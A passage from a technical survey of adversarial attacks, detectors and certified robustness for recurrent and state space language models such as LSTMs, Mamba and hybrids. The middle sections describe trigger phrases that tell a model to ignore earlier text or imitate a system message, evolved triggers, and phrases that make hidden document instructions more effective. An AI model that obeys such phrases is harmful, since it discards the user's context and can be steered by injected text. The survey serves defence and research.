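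Olivier and Raj have no firm explanation. The two attacks may fail for different reasons. An attack that follows gradients can get stuck when the gradients are uninformative, which makes the network look robust even though a better search would fool it. The same could happen with text, including in Michel and colleagues' tests, where every swap came from a gradient estimate.

### State space models

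Few studies have tested ordinary word-swap attacks on the newer recurrent designs. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) ran what they believe is the first such study of S4, a predecessor of Mamba whose multipliers are the same for every token. They gave S4, a BiLSTM and a convolutional network the same GloVe embeddings. S4 labelled 88.1% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly but was vulnerable to the attacks. After the same defensive training, S4 was 49.4% accurate under the PWWS attack, while the BiLSTM was 76.8% accurate. S4 may be weaker, or the defence may suit it less well.

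Without a defence, neither the BiLSTM nor the convolutional network was consistently easier to fool. On IMDB, three attacks reduced the BiLSTM to between 0.2% and 1.6% accuracy and the convolutional network to between 0.6% and 2.6%. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, the convolutional network did worse, with 4.9% to 7.2% accuracy compared with 6.5% to 12.2% for the BiLSTM. Bouri and Saoud did not test a Transformer with the same embeddings.

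*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared S4, Mamba, two related models and Mega, which adds attention to a state space layer. The networks read small photographs pixel by pixel. After ordinary training, all five fell to under 1% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, so attention alone gave no protection.

Qi and colleagues then trained the networks on attacked pictures and concluded that attention helps them benefit from this training. Mega kept the highest accuracy on unaltered pictures, but its robustness depended on the training method. With TRADES, it labelled 37.5% of the strongly attacked pictures correctly, compared with 27 to 33% for the others. With PGD-AT, another common method, Mega came last at 25.8% and Mamba first at 33.1%.

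A matched test of Mamba against a Transformer on text would be feasible. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (2026) describes a Mamba model and a Transformer with about 50 million weights each, the same tokenizer and no pretraining. But that study measured efficiency, not robustness, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of such matched models under word-swap attacks.

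The best-supported claim so far is that an LSTM classifier without pretraining is usually easier to fool with a few word swaps than a fine-tuned BERT. Recurrence may account for part of that gap in sentiment classification, but the evidence for this comes from one small BERT and 100 reviews. It doesn't extend to all Transformers or all kinds of edit, or show how Mamba would compare.

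## Can a few words erase what a recurrent network remembers?

Besides swapping words, an attacker may be able to add a short phrase that makes a recurrent network lose information from earlier passages, even if those passages are unchanged. This might work because the network can access earlier text only through its hidden state, which changes with every new token.

### How added tokens overwrite the state

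At each token, Mamba multiplies its old state by A_t and adds new content. Over L added tokens, these steps combine into:

```
new state  =  (A_L × ... × A_2 × A_1) × old state  +  what the L tokens wrote
```

If no multiplier is larger than r, at most r^L of the old state remains after L tokens. Six tokens leave at most 1.6% when r = 0.5, but can leave as much as 53% when r = 0.9.

Shrinking the state doesn't by itself change the label. If six words with the value 0 follow "dull little film" in the toy network, the state goes from −0.211 to about −0.003 and the label stays negative, but any next word with a value above 0.002 would flip it. An effective trigger therefore has to write new content to the state as well as erase the old. Le Mercier and colleagues count the old state as overwritten once what remains of it is smaller than the most that one trigger token can write. If the old state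 is ten times that maximum and r is 0.5, four tokens are enough.

This derivation shows that erasure is possible if suitable tokens exist, but it doesn't show that they exist. All the multipliers in Mamba are below 1, so ordinary text shrinks the state too. Some entries fade much more slowly than others, and a trigger has to shrink these as well. For example, a step size of 5 nearly erases an entry whose A is −1 but leaves 95% of one whose A is −0.01.

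A Transformer is protected from this kind of erasure because later tokens can't change its stored records of earlier ones. A misleading phrase can still draw attention away from the relevant text, but that text remains available when a question arrives.

Le Mercier and colleagues used their random-token search to look for triggers that erase earlier text from the state of Mamba's first layer. They compared the state after a text plus a trigger with the state after the trigger alone, which would be identical if the text had left no trace. The best six-token trigger, a nonsense string, gave a cosine similarity of 0.997. The small remaining trace might still be enough to answer a question, so the effect on answers must be tested separately.

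### A memory test with paper abstracts

For that test, Le Mercier and colleagues built a benchmark called RoBench-25 from 120 abstracts of papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Each abstract comes with one question whose answer is "True" and one whose answer is "False". In the main test, a prompt contains the abstract in question, a trigger phrase, six unrelated abstracts and then the questions. Some prompts also begin with a warning to disregard any instruction to forget, or include a reminder about the first abstract just before the questions. The score rescales accuracy so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1:

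```
score  =  (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5,  or 0 if this is negative
```

Le Mercier and colleagues wrote seven trigger phrases by hand, without using the model's weights. Some are commands to ignore what came before, and others imitate a system message or a model's answer that its memory is gone. They mainly compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, a Transformer of the same size trained on the same data.

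| Instructions in the prompt | Mamba, no phrase | Mamba, average of seven phrases | Pythia, no phrase | Pythia, average of seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| Warning | 0.192 | 0.120 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Reminder | 0.275 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.086 |
| Both | 0.208 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.016 |

Without extra instructions, the phrases lowered Mamba's score by an average of 62%. In accuracy, this is only a drop from 62% to about 55%, because Mamba was already not far above guessing. In the other three settings, the score fell by an average of 37% to 43%. With all four settings pooled, five of the seven phrases lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. The other two lowered it by less than two points each.

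Mamba's low score without a phrase makes these results harder to interpret. Over the four settings, it still answered 61.5% of 960 questions correctly. These were the same 240 questions asked four times, so they are weaker evidence than 960 different questions, but 61.5% would be clearly above chance even for 240. The prompts may also be near the limit of what the models can handle, since seven abstracts average about 1,830 tokens in total and both models have a context window of 2,048.

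The low scores matter more for the comparison with Pythia, whose score had almost no room to fall. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore also tested SmolLM3-3B, a Transformer trained to follow instructions. It scored 1.000 without a phrase in every setting and never fell below 0.983 with one. A capable Transformer clearly resists these phrases, but the comparison with Mamba isn't fair because Mamba has no instruction training. SmolLM3 may also be able to lose some information and still answer correctly. A fairer test would use an instruction-trained Mamba of similar size, but Le Mercier and colleagues know of none.

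Most of Mamba's drop in accuracy doesn't depend on an instruction to forget. A test compared two imitation answers, one stating that the earlier text had been deleted and the other that it had been kept. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points after the first and 5.4 after the second.

This doesn't prove that the phrases overload the state, though. In ordinary text, a finished answer often marks the end of a topic, so Mamba may have learned to clear part of its state there. The phrases would then trigger this useful response at the wrong time.

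### Evolving stronger triggers

Le Mercier and colleagues next used a genetic algorithm with access to Mamba's internals. Each run evolved a population of ten token sequences for up to 10,000 generations, using up to 100,000 queries. The algorithm scored each sequence by the first-layer similarity from the earlier test, so a sequence could score well without causing a wrong answer.

Every run raised the similarity above 0.998, higher than the random-token search reached. Yet most of the evolved triggers lowered the RoBench-25 score less than the hand-written phrases did. Overwriting the first layer's state almost completely is therefore not enough to make Mamba fail. The network has 64 layers, each with its own state, and the later layers may retain information that the first has lost.

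A second search used a different fitness function, the size of layer 29's output vector just after the trigger. Le Mercier and colleagues had found that phrases with larger outputs in the middle layers tended to do more damage. The best trigger from this search was again nonsensical, but it lowered the score to 0.117. They report that it did more damage than six of the seven hand-written phrases, but this is true only in the setting with a reminder. In the setting without instructions, five of the seven phrases did more damage than the trigger.

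The link between layer 29 and failure is also less certain than it looks. Le Mercier and colleagues report a correlation of −0.97 between the size of layer 29's output and the score, but the figures in their tables give this value only if one of the seven phrases has a score of 0. The phrase would get that score from a fault they describe elsewhere in the paper, in which a program cut off the first letter of each answer and marked "rue" and "alse" as wrong. Its corrected score is 0.275, the same as with no phrase, and using that score reduces the correlation to about −0.10. Leaving the phrase out gives about −0.94. The size of the output therefore tracks the damage from the other six phrases well, but it is largest for this phrase, which does almost no damage.

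One first-layer run produced a much stronger trigger, which contained the special token that marks the end of a document. Le Mercier and colleagues report that it reduced Mamba to guessing, but it did the same to Pythia, which has no recurrent state to overwrite. Three instruction-trained Transformers resisted it. This token separates unrelated documents in training data, so training could teach both kinds of network to disregard what comes before it. The answer-cutting fault also explains Mamba's score of zero with the special token alone, and Le Mercier and colleagues don't say whether they scored the longer evolved trigger again after the correction.

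### Mamba-2 and hybrid models

Mamba-2 divides each layer into units called heads and multiplies each head's whole state by a single number. A token that makes this number small erases that state, but an attacker has to do this in many heads at once.

Le Mercier and colleagues tested a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters in the setting with a reminder. Without a trigger, it scored 0.117, or 134 correct answers out of 240, when guessing would give 120 on average. Three of the seven trigger phrases raised its score, one of them to 0.267. The score without a trigger was too close to chance to measure memory loss reliably.

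They then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, propose new phrases one at a time after seeing the scores of earlier ones. Of 95 phrases, 37 reduced Mamba-2's score to 0. All 37 imitated the start of an answer, which matches the result for the first Mamba. But the search scored phrases on the benchmark itself, so some of the 37 probably succeeded partly by chance.

The same method produced 146 phrases for the original Mamba, but 38 of them only exploited the answer-cutting fault. The best of the others lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 51.7%, about the same as a good hand-written phrase.

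Models that combine recurrent layers with attention did much better:

| Model | Layers | No phrase | With hand-written phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, 52 billion parameters | Seven of every eight use Mamba | 0.992–1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30 billion parameters | 23 Mamba-2, 6 attention | 0.892 | 0.683–1.000 |

Only one phrase lowered Nemotron's score, to 0.683, and its other six scores were at or above the score without a phrase. That phrase was the one with the cut-off answers, which had little effect on Mamba once the score was corrected, so it is unclear whether Nemotron's lower score comes from the same weakness. The evolved trigger with the special token reduced Jamba's score to zero, while the special token alone barely affected Nemotron, which scored 0.958. In a separate test, similar phrases made instructions hidden in a document more effective against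 Jamba, by a larger margin than against two Llama Transformers.

A likely reason hybrids resist is that they use attention to retrieve information from the prompt. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a fact in prompts of up to 4,096 tokens and asked an earlier version of Jamba and two RecurrentGemma hybrids to find it. Switching off all attention heads reduced accuracy to 0% in all three models, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. Keeping about 15% of the heads on was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

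*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers converted most of a Llama model's attention heads into state space heads, then tested the effect of removing each head one at a time. Of the 20 attention heads they had kept, 11 were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 state space heads.

Neither experiment shows that a hybrid could work without its recurrent layers. In the models that Zeng and colleagues tested, those layers built the queries for attention. Jamba's near-perfect scores suggest that the hand-written phrases seldom disrupt those queries, at least on a simple true-or-false task.

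### Detecting an overwritten state

In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) built a detector that reads a document before any other model does. It runs the text through Mamba, computes up to 409 numbers per token from the layers' outputs, and uses decision trees to classify each token as harmless or malicious. It processes about 1,000 tokens per second.

The test used 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: one unaltered, one with one or two trigger phrases, and one with harmless phrases in the same positions. Results are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. For whole documents, F1 was 99.3% when training included the same 15 phrases as the test, 96.9% when training left out the phrase being tested, and 91.6% on average when training left out a whole group of five similar phrases. The hardest group scored 82.2%.

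A third of the test documents contained a trigger, and the detector's alarms would be less reliable than these scores suggest if triggers were rarer. If only one résumé in a hundred contained one, then at the same error rates about seven in ten alarms would be correct for familiar phrases, but only about one in twelve for the hardest group. The detector's worst false alarms involved ordinary features of a résumé, such as semicolons, dashes and the word "I".

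CLASP may also be recognising a style of phrase more than a loss of memory. At least two of the kinds of phrase it learned to flag closely resemble the two that caused no significant drop on RoBench-25. Le Mercier and colleagues have not tested CLASP on evolved triggers, on other types of document or against an attacker who knows how it works.

SpectralGuard, the detector that Bonetto proposed, directly measures the largest multiplier on the old state for each token and layer. If even that one is small, the whole state is fading. A simple classifier then combines the measurements from all 24 layers of a small Mamba model. On 250 malicious and 250 harmless prompts, SpectralGuard reached an F1 of 0.961. Against an attacker who tried to imitate the measurements of harmless text, its F1 fell to 0.842, and it missed 20% of attacks and raised false alarms on 10% of harmless prompts.

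The malicious prompts in SpectralGuard's main test were shuffled words, and the harmless ones were Wikipedia sentences. A detector could separate these without detecting any loss of memory, and the multipliers suggest that this happened. In one layer, the largest multiplier averaged 0.9090 for the malicious prompts and 0.9086 for the harmless ones, so the shuffled text wasn't erasing the state any faster. A version of SpectralGuard that used only this layer raised false alarms on about two thirds of harmless prompts.

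Bonetto's proof that the method catches every memory-erasing attack assumes that every such attack lowers the largest multiplier. Suppose that at each token, an attack kept 98% of one of a state's 16 entries but only 30% of each of the others. Most of the memory would soon be gone, but the largest multiplier would still be 0.98. Bonetto acknowledges that such attacks could escape detection.

### Failure without an attacker

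Recurrent models can also lose track of a text even without an attack. Because their state has a fixed size, they can in principle read a text of any length, but they often do worse on texts longer than those in training. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) shows this for all three generations of Mamba, whose predictions got worse beyond the training length of 2,048 tokens.

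 The theory of why this happens is still limited, as *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* acknowledges.

The cause doesn't seem to be simple forgetting. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured how much the start of a text affects a model's prediction at the end, by comparing its predictions with and without the first t tokens:

```
influence of the first t tokens  =  ½ × Σ | q(word | whole text) − q(word | text without them) |
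```

Here q is the probability of each possible next word, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If two words have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 with the whole text, and 0.4 and 0.6 without its beginning, the beginning's influence is 0.3. For distant tokens in ordinary text, the influence should be close to 0. In a Mamba-2 model reading texts four times its training length, the earliest tokens had a large influence, so old content was interfering with the use of recent content, whereas a trigger phrase is supposed to erase old content.

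Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute the failure to states that did not occur in training. Training starts every text from a state of zero and stops after, say, 2,048 tokens, so the model learns to use only the states that occur within that span. In a small Mamba-2 model, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048.

Researchers tested this explanation by giving Mamba-2 models a little extra training that began from other states. Random noise hardly helped. Noise with the same mean and spread as real final states worked for the medium-sized models but not for the largest. Starting from the actual final state of another text worked for all of them. About 0.1% of the original amount of training was enough to extend good predictions from 2,000 tokens to 128,000. After this training, the models' states were larger than before at almost every position,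 so the models had failed because the states were unfamiliar, not because they were large.

*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) offers a different explanation, that a model never learns to forget if its state has more capacity than its training texts require. Mamba-2 models could almost always recall a five-digit number from a text of up to 8,000 tokens, but did poorly beyond 16,000, even when the number had appeared very recently. Both explanations predict that longer training texts will help. But in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026), training length strongly affected whether Mamba handled longer inputs, while the size of the state had no observable effect. This favours the explanation based on unfamiliar states, though the test used images.

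A state can also fail by growing. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *KDA+*, studied Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent linear-attention design that erases old content along a slightly different direction from the one it uses to read it. This mismatch can enlarge the state at a step meant to shrink it. With texts of 64,000 tokens, numerical errors ended three of eight pretraining runs. When they replayed one failed run, the state overflowed at token 52,736, and it kept growing even when they blocked all new writing after the first 64 tokens. Long before the overflow, nearly all of the state's content lay along a single direction, which left little room for separate facts. A detector that checks only for small multipliers would miss this failure.

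Models without recurrence also have trouble with long inputs. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compared three models that generate text in blocks, all trained on 1,024 tokens. At about twice that length, the attention model found a hidden number 12% of the time, a hybrid 53% and a Mamba model 76%. At 16 times the training length, Mamba still found it 22% of the time and the attention model never found it.

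Unfamiliar states might also explain part of the damage from trigger phrases. A phrase that pushes the network into a state it never reached in training could cause errors even if much of the earlier text were still recoverable. In that case, extra training from varied starting states might protect against triggers as well as long texts. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this training only on long texts, and Le Mercier and colleagues tested triggers only on models that hadn't received it.

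## Can failures be trained away or proved absent?

A recurrent network can answer every test example correctly and still fail on simple inputs outside the test set. Retraining on known failures removes some of them, but a new search usually finds more. To rule out failures, researchers have to calculate bounds on what the network can output for every permitted change to an input.

### Errors behind a perfect test score

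Hidden errors are easiest to study in formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, because the rule determines the right answer for every string. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained LSTMs and GRUs to accept strings that follow a rule and reject all others. They then extracted from each network a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each character in a string moves the machine from one state to another, and the final state determines whether it accepts the string.

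The extraction relies on L*, a standard algorithm that learns an automaton from queries, with the trained network supplying the answers:

1. L* submits strings to the network and builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. The method builds a second automaton from the network's hidden states. It divides the space of possible hidden states into regions, starting with just one, and treats each region as a state of the automaton.
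3. It explores the two automata side by side, looking for a conflict between them.
4. When it finds one, it runs the strings involved through the network. If the network contradicts the L* automaton, L* receives the string as a counterexample and revises its automaton. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the method splits one of them.
5. It repeats this until the two automata agree or time runs out.

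A counterexample shows only that the network and the automaton classify a string differently, and either classification could be wrong. Because the rule is exact, Weiss and colleagues could check which one was wrong.

One LSTM learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on both its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found that it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Each took less than four seconds to find, while random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds.

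A GRU trained on about 44,600 strings to recognise balanced brackets also scored 100% on its training data. Most of the counterexamples for this network were balanced strings, each nested one level deeper than the latest automaton could handle. The second-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted.

The method is less good at describing a network that has learned something complicated. For the email network, it took about three minutes to produce an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. Even when the two automata agree, both may differ from the network, so agreement isn't a proof. The alphabets also had at most 38 characters, whereas a film-review classifier reads thousands of different words and has no exact rule to check counterexamples against.

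A much larger test set helps but can still miss rare errors. Weiss and colleagues cite an LSTM-based system that converts written numbers to a standard form. It trained on 22 million examples and made no errors on 2.2 million others, but it made a few on a further 240,000.

### Measuring how much of a network a test has used

Software testers record which parts of a program their tests have run, because tests can't catch a bug in code they never run. Several groups have adapted this idea to neural networks. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's units whose value exceeds a threshold on at least one test input.

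The toy network shows the weakness of this measure. If each step's hidden state counts as one unit and the threshold is 0.5, the text "Tuesday Tuesday Tuesday" reaches full coverage by itself, because all three of its states exceed 0.7. How the network handles "dull little film" remains untested.

*RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in a two-layer LSTM language model that reads ten words at a time. Counting one unit per layer at each step gives 20 units, and at most four inputs covered them all. A search guided by neuron coverage then found no adversarial inputs for this model.

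Newer measures take account of how recurrent networks work. *testRNN*, by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), uses three such measures for LSTMs. Cell coverage counts the steps at which a test input has caused a large change in the hidden state. Gate coverage counts the steps at which the forget gate has retained a large share of the cell's memory. Sequence coverage counts patterns in the hidden state over several consecutive steps. For text, the tool creates new tests by replacing words with synonyms and randomly inserting, swapping or deleting words.

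testRNN treats the right answer as unchanged if the altered input lies within a set distance of the original. This check can miss a reversal of meaning, as can the similarity scores used in text attacks.

Guo and colleagues count how many entries of the hidden state have been the largest at some point. Their search tries to raise this coverage while also pushing the LSTM's states into unusual combinations. The search raised the language model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, from 150 to 285, but replacing words at random raised it to 230. A text with an out-of-place word is inherently harder to predict, so only part of the increase reflects a fault in the model.

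High coverage is also weak evidence of robustness. Guo and colleagues found that the correlation between coverage and the damage done was weakly positive or negative. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) came to a similar conclusion in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, after comparing 100 image networks, including some retrained on adversarial examples. Coverage can suggest new places to look for errors, but many errors may remain even at full coverage.

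### Retraining on the failures

Adversarial training means adding adversarial texts to the training data with their original labels and training the network again. It can correct the network's errors on those texts but leave it failing on similar ones. Suppose the toy network gives both "movie" and "flick" the value 0.15, so that either word makes "dull little film" positive when it replaces "film". Training on "dull little movie" with a negative label might lower the value of "movie" but leave "flick" unchanged. The network would then classify "dull little movie" correctly but still classify "dull little flick" as positive.

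Alzantot and colleagues used their genetic algorithm to alter 1,000 training reviews, added these to the 25,000 originals and retrained the LSTM from scratch. The new network labelled nearly all the added texts correctly, but was no more robust when they attacked it on test reviews.

Zang and colleagues had slightly more success with a BiLSTM. For each of three attacks, they made 692 adversarial sentences from the SST-2 training set, a tenth of its size, and retrained the network with them. They then ran all three attacks on each retrained network. The last column is for a network trained on 692 swarm examples that people had selected as valid. All changes are in percentage points.

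| Attack | Success before | After training on genetic examples | On greedy examples | On swarm examples | On valid swarm examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 67.7% | −2.6 | −0.6 | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Greedy | 73.3% | −2.7 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −3.5 |
| Swarm | 93.8% | −1.1 | 0.0 | −2.9 | −4.3 |

Retraining helped, but the swarm attack still succeeded on about nine sentences in ten. Retraining on examples from the greedy attack gave the most protection against that attack and none against the swarm attack. Because the gains were small, some of the differences could come from chance variation between training runs.

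Choosing valid examples also mattered. People's answers suggested that the original label was wrong for about 30% of the swarm's test examples. If the same was true of its training examples, the network may have learned a wrong answer from about 200 of the 692.

The two studies don't really contradict each other. Alzantot and colleagues' examples made up only about 4% of the enlarged training set, and their reviews were much longer, which allowed far more combinations of swaps. They also gave no figures for the attack on the retrained network, so a change of two or three points might have looked like no change.

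Training on many more altered examples helps further. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added four randomly altered copies of each review to an LSTM's training data. Its accuracy under a genetic attack rose from 6.9% to 33.0%. But the median IMDB review had 10³¹ versions under the permitted word substitutions, so any practical number of copies misses nearly all of them.

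In image recognition, adversarial training usually searches for new failures throughout training, so that the examples still fool the network as it changes. This is slow for text. At the speed of Alzantot and colleagues' search, one pass through 25,000 reviews would take over 12 days on a single graphics card. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a faster attack during training, but Jia and colleagues point out that a more thorough search could still fool the resulting networks.

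### Bounding every change at once

Interval bound propagation checks all permitted changes to a text at once. It replaces every number in the network's calculation with a lower and an upper limit, which gives a range containing every output the network could produce for those changes. If the whole range gives the right label, no permitted change can cause an error.

Suppose each word's value in "dull little film" may move up or down by 0.1:

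| Step | Word | Range of x_t | Range of 0.5 × h_(t-1) + x_t | Range of h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull | −0.9 to −0.7 | −0.9 to −0.7 | −0.716 to −0.604 |
| 2 | little | 0 to 0.2 | −0.358 to −0.102 | −0.344 to −0.102 |
| 3 | film | −0.2 to 0 | −0.372 to −0.051 | −0.356 to −0.051 |

The last state is always between −0.356 and −0.051, so the label is negative. These bounds cover infinitely many combinations of word values, and computing them takes about twice the work of running the network once.

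If the values may move by 0.3, the last state's upper limit is 0.276 and the proof fails. The network can make an error here, because the values −0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 bring the last state to 0.276. The limits are exact because raising a word's value or the old state always raises the new state. In a larger network, a failed proof can also mean that the limits are too wide. Even in the toy network, the dictionary may contain no words with those three values.

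For real words, Jia and colleagues start from a list of permitted replacements for each word. They look up the embeddings of the word and its replacements, and take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These values define a box that contains all those embeddings, along with many points that don't correspond to any word. The network then processes a box for each word instead of a vector.

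### Why gates and long texts make the bounds loose

An LSTM multiplies its gates by other values, which themselves depend on the same input. Interval arithmetic finds the range of a product by multiplying the limits in all four combinations:

```
lower limit of a × b  =  the smallest of  a_lo b_lo,  a_lo b_hi,  a_hi b_lo,  a_hi b_hi
upper limit of a × b  =  the largest of the same four products
```

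This treats the two numbers as independent. Suppose a word's value x lies between −1 and 1, the gate is σ(2x) and the new content is tanh(−x). The gate ranges from 0.119 to 0.881 and the content from −0.762 to 0.762, so the calculated upper limit for their product is 0.881 × 0.762 = 0.671. But the gate is largest when x is 1 and the content is largest when x is −1, and their product never exceeds 0.125.

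When interval bounds are calculated for a recurrent network, each step's overestimate carries into the next. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example with no gates. At each step, a state with two entries turns by 45 degrees and shrinks to 85% of its length, and then the new input changes both entries slightly. Intervals can describe only an upright box, so a turned box has to be enclosed in a larger upright one. The calculated box therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 per step while the real state shrinks. If each input may vary by 0.01, the state always stays within 0.047 of zero, but the calculated limits are ±0.93 after 20 steps and about ±227 after 50.

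Xie and Alanwar found similar growth in trained two-layer LSTMs and GRUs that classify film reviews. On the median review, the effect of a small change to the state shrank from step to step, but the interval limits grew by 17% to 132% per token. They then measured how much a single token's embedding could change before the proof failed. For a token 16 places from the end, the permitted change was at most about 0.01% of that for a token at the end. Intervals could prove nothing for a token 128 places from the end.

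Loose bounds also affect networks that aren't recurrent. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds became useless for BERT because they grow exponentially with the number of layers. In a recurrent network, though, every extra word acts like another layer. *STR-Cert* (2024), a study of systems that read text in pictures, reports that as the permitted changes grew, two designs with LSTMs were harder to certify than a Transformer that predicts all the characters in parallel.

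### Training a network so that the proof works

Since loose bounds depend partly on the weights, a network can learn weights that keep the bounds tight. Jia and colleagues trained theirs to minimise this sum:

```
(1 − κ) × loss on the real text  +  κ × upper limit of the loss over all permitted texts
```

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards a tight worst case, and κ sets the balance. Starting with the full boxes makes training harder, so the boxes started at zero size and were gradually enlarged. An added layer adjusts each word's embedding before the boxes are drawn, which lets training move a word and its substitutes closer together. For the toy network, shrinking the permitted movement from 0.3 to 0.1 in this way would make the failed proof succeed.

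Giving all synonyms the same embedding would also merge words with opposite meanings, because synonyms form chains. When Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its permitted substitutes, then with the substitutes of those, and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They tested the method on 1,000 IMDB reviews with a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states. The substitutes came from Alzantot and colleagues' rules, slightly modified, and the attack was a genetic algorithm with 40 rounds instead of 20. These are the LSTM's results:

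| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| With four altered copies of each review | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The two columns give upper and lower limits on the share of reviews that the network labels correctly under every combination of the permitted swaps. The attack result is an upper limit because an attack can miss errors, and the proof gives the lower limit. The true share is between 63.0% and 64.7% for the certified LSTM, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 33% for the LSTM trained on altered copies.

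The LSTM did worse than the other two designs with the same training. A convolutional network had 75.0% accuracy under attack and 74.2% proved accuracy, and a network that averages word vectors, ignoring word order, had 70.5% and 68.9%. Jia and colleagues suggest that the long chain of calculations in an LSTM may magnify any looseness in the bounds.

Certified training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each round of training took two to four times as long. Computing the proofs for 1,000 reviews took five seconds with this network, whereas testing it with the genetic attack took over three hours.

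### Tighter bounds

Other methods calculate tighter approximate bounds for networks that were not trained to be provable. They approximate because exact methods, as *RNN-Guard* (2023) notes, work only for small piecewise-linear networks. This excludes ordinary LSTMs, which use the curved functions tanh and σ. *POPQORN* (2019), an early method for simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, computes how far an input can move before an error becomes possible.

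In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) replaced boxes with zonotopes, which record how quantities vary together. A zonotope represents each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns ε, each between −1 and 1. Suppose one entry of a state is 0.5 + 0.1ε and another is 0.3 − 0.1ε. Intervals put their sum between 0.6 and 1.0, but in a zonotope the two ε terms cancel and the sum is exactly 0.8. Adding numbers and multiplying them by fixed weights loses no precision, but products of two uncertain numbers and functions such as tanh still need an approximation.

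For a simple recurrent network that read handwritten digits as sequences, the distance Cert-RNN could prove safe was on average 1.86 times the distance POPQORN could. For a small LSTM, Cert-RNN took 2.66 minutes and POPQORN took 46.78. Du and colleagues also used Cert-RNN to compare defences, and found that two kinds of adversarial training increased provable robustness only slightly, while training with interval bounds increased it greatly.

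Much of the later work focuses on the products inside an LSTM, or on the steps where a loose approximation does the most harm. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) enclose the possible values in flat-sided shapes and adjust them by gradient descent to make the proof succeed. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) approximates the product of σ and tanh more closely. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) split the range of a hidden state into parts and prove robustness for each part separately. Every split multiplies the number of cases, so they split only at the steps that most affect the result.

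Ryou and colleagues tested their method on images, speech and motion-sensor data, and Lin and Hong tested theirs on images and pen strokes. Success on these inputs doesn't show how well the methods would handle a long review in which an attacker may replace every word.

Xie and Alanwar used tighter methods to extend the proofs to tokens further back in review classifiers. On most reviews, zonotopes with many unknowns still permitted at least a tenth as much change to a token 128 places back in a GRU, or 512 places back in an LSTM, as to a token next to the end. Another method, which replaces intervals with linear limits throughout, met the same threshold at 64 places on every review they tested but took nearly three minutes per bound.

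### What a certificate covers

All these proofs concern one input and a fixed set of changes to it:

| Certificate | Changes it covers |
|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Every combination of listed word substitutes in one text of unchanged length |
| *POPQORN* and Du and colleagues | Every movement of the input's numbers within a set distance |
| Zhang (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* | Edits described by a short program, such as replacing words with synonyms or duplicating them |

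A proof that covers every point within a set distance of a word's embedding may cover few real edits to a text. That region may contain no other word, in which case the proof rules out only changes that nobody could make, and a common synonym may lie just outside it. Zhang's method also covers edits that change the text's length, such as duplicating a word, which a proof limited to substitutions can't handle. It uses the LSTM's step-by-step structure to process whole sets of possible inputs together.

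Jia and colleagues' proof succeeded for 63.0% of 1,000 test reviews, and each new review needs its own proof. The proof doesn't cover misspellings, paraphrases or an inserted trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes". It also doesn't make a network less confident about nonsense, which Feng and colleagues tried to do with entropy training.

A certificate's value also depends on its list of substitutes, and lists based on counter-fitted embeddings often include words that match the wrong sense of the original word. If some combination of listed swaps turns a negative review into a positive one, a network certified to label the original negative is guaranteed to mislabel the positive version as negative too.

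### Certificates for Mamba and texts of any length

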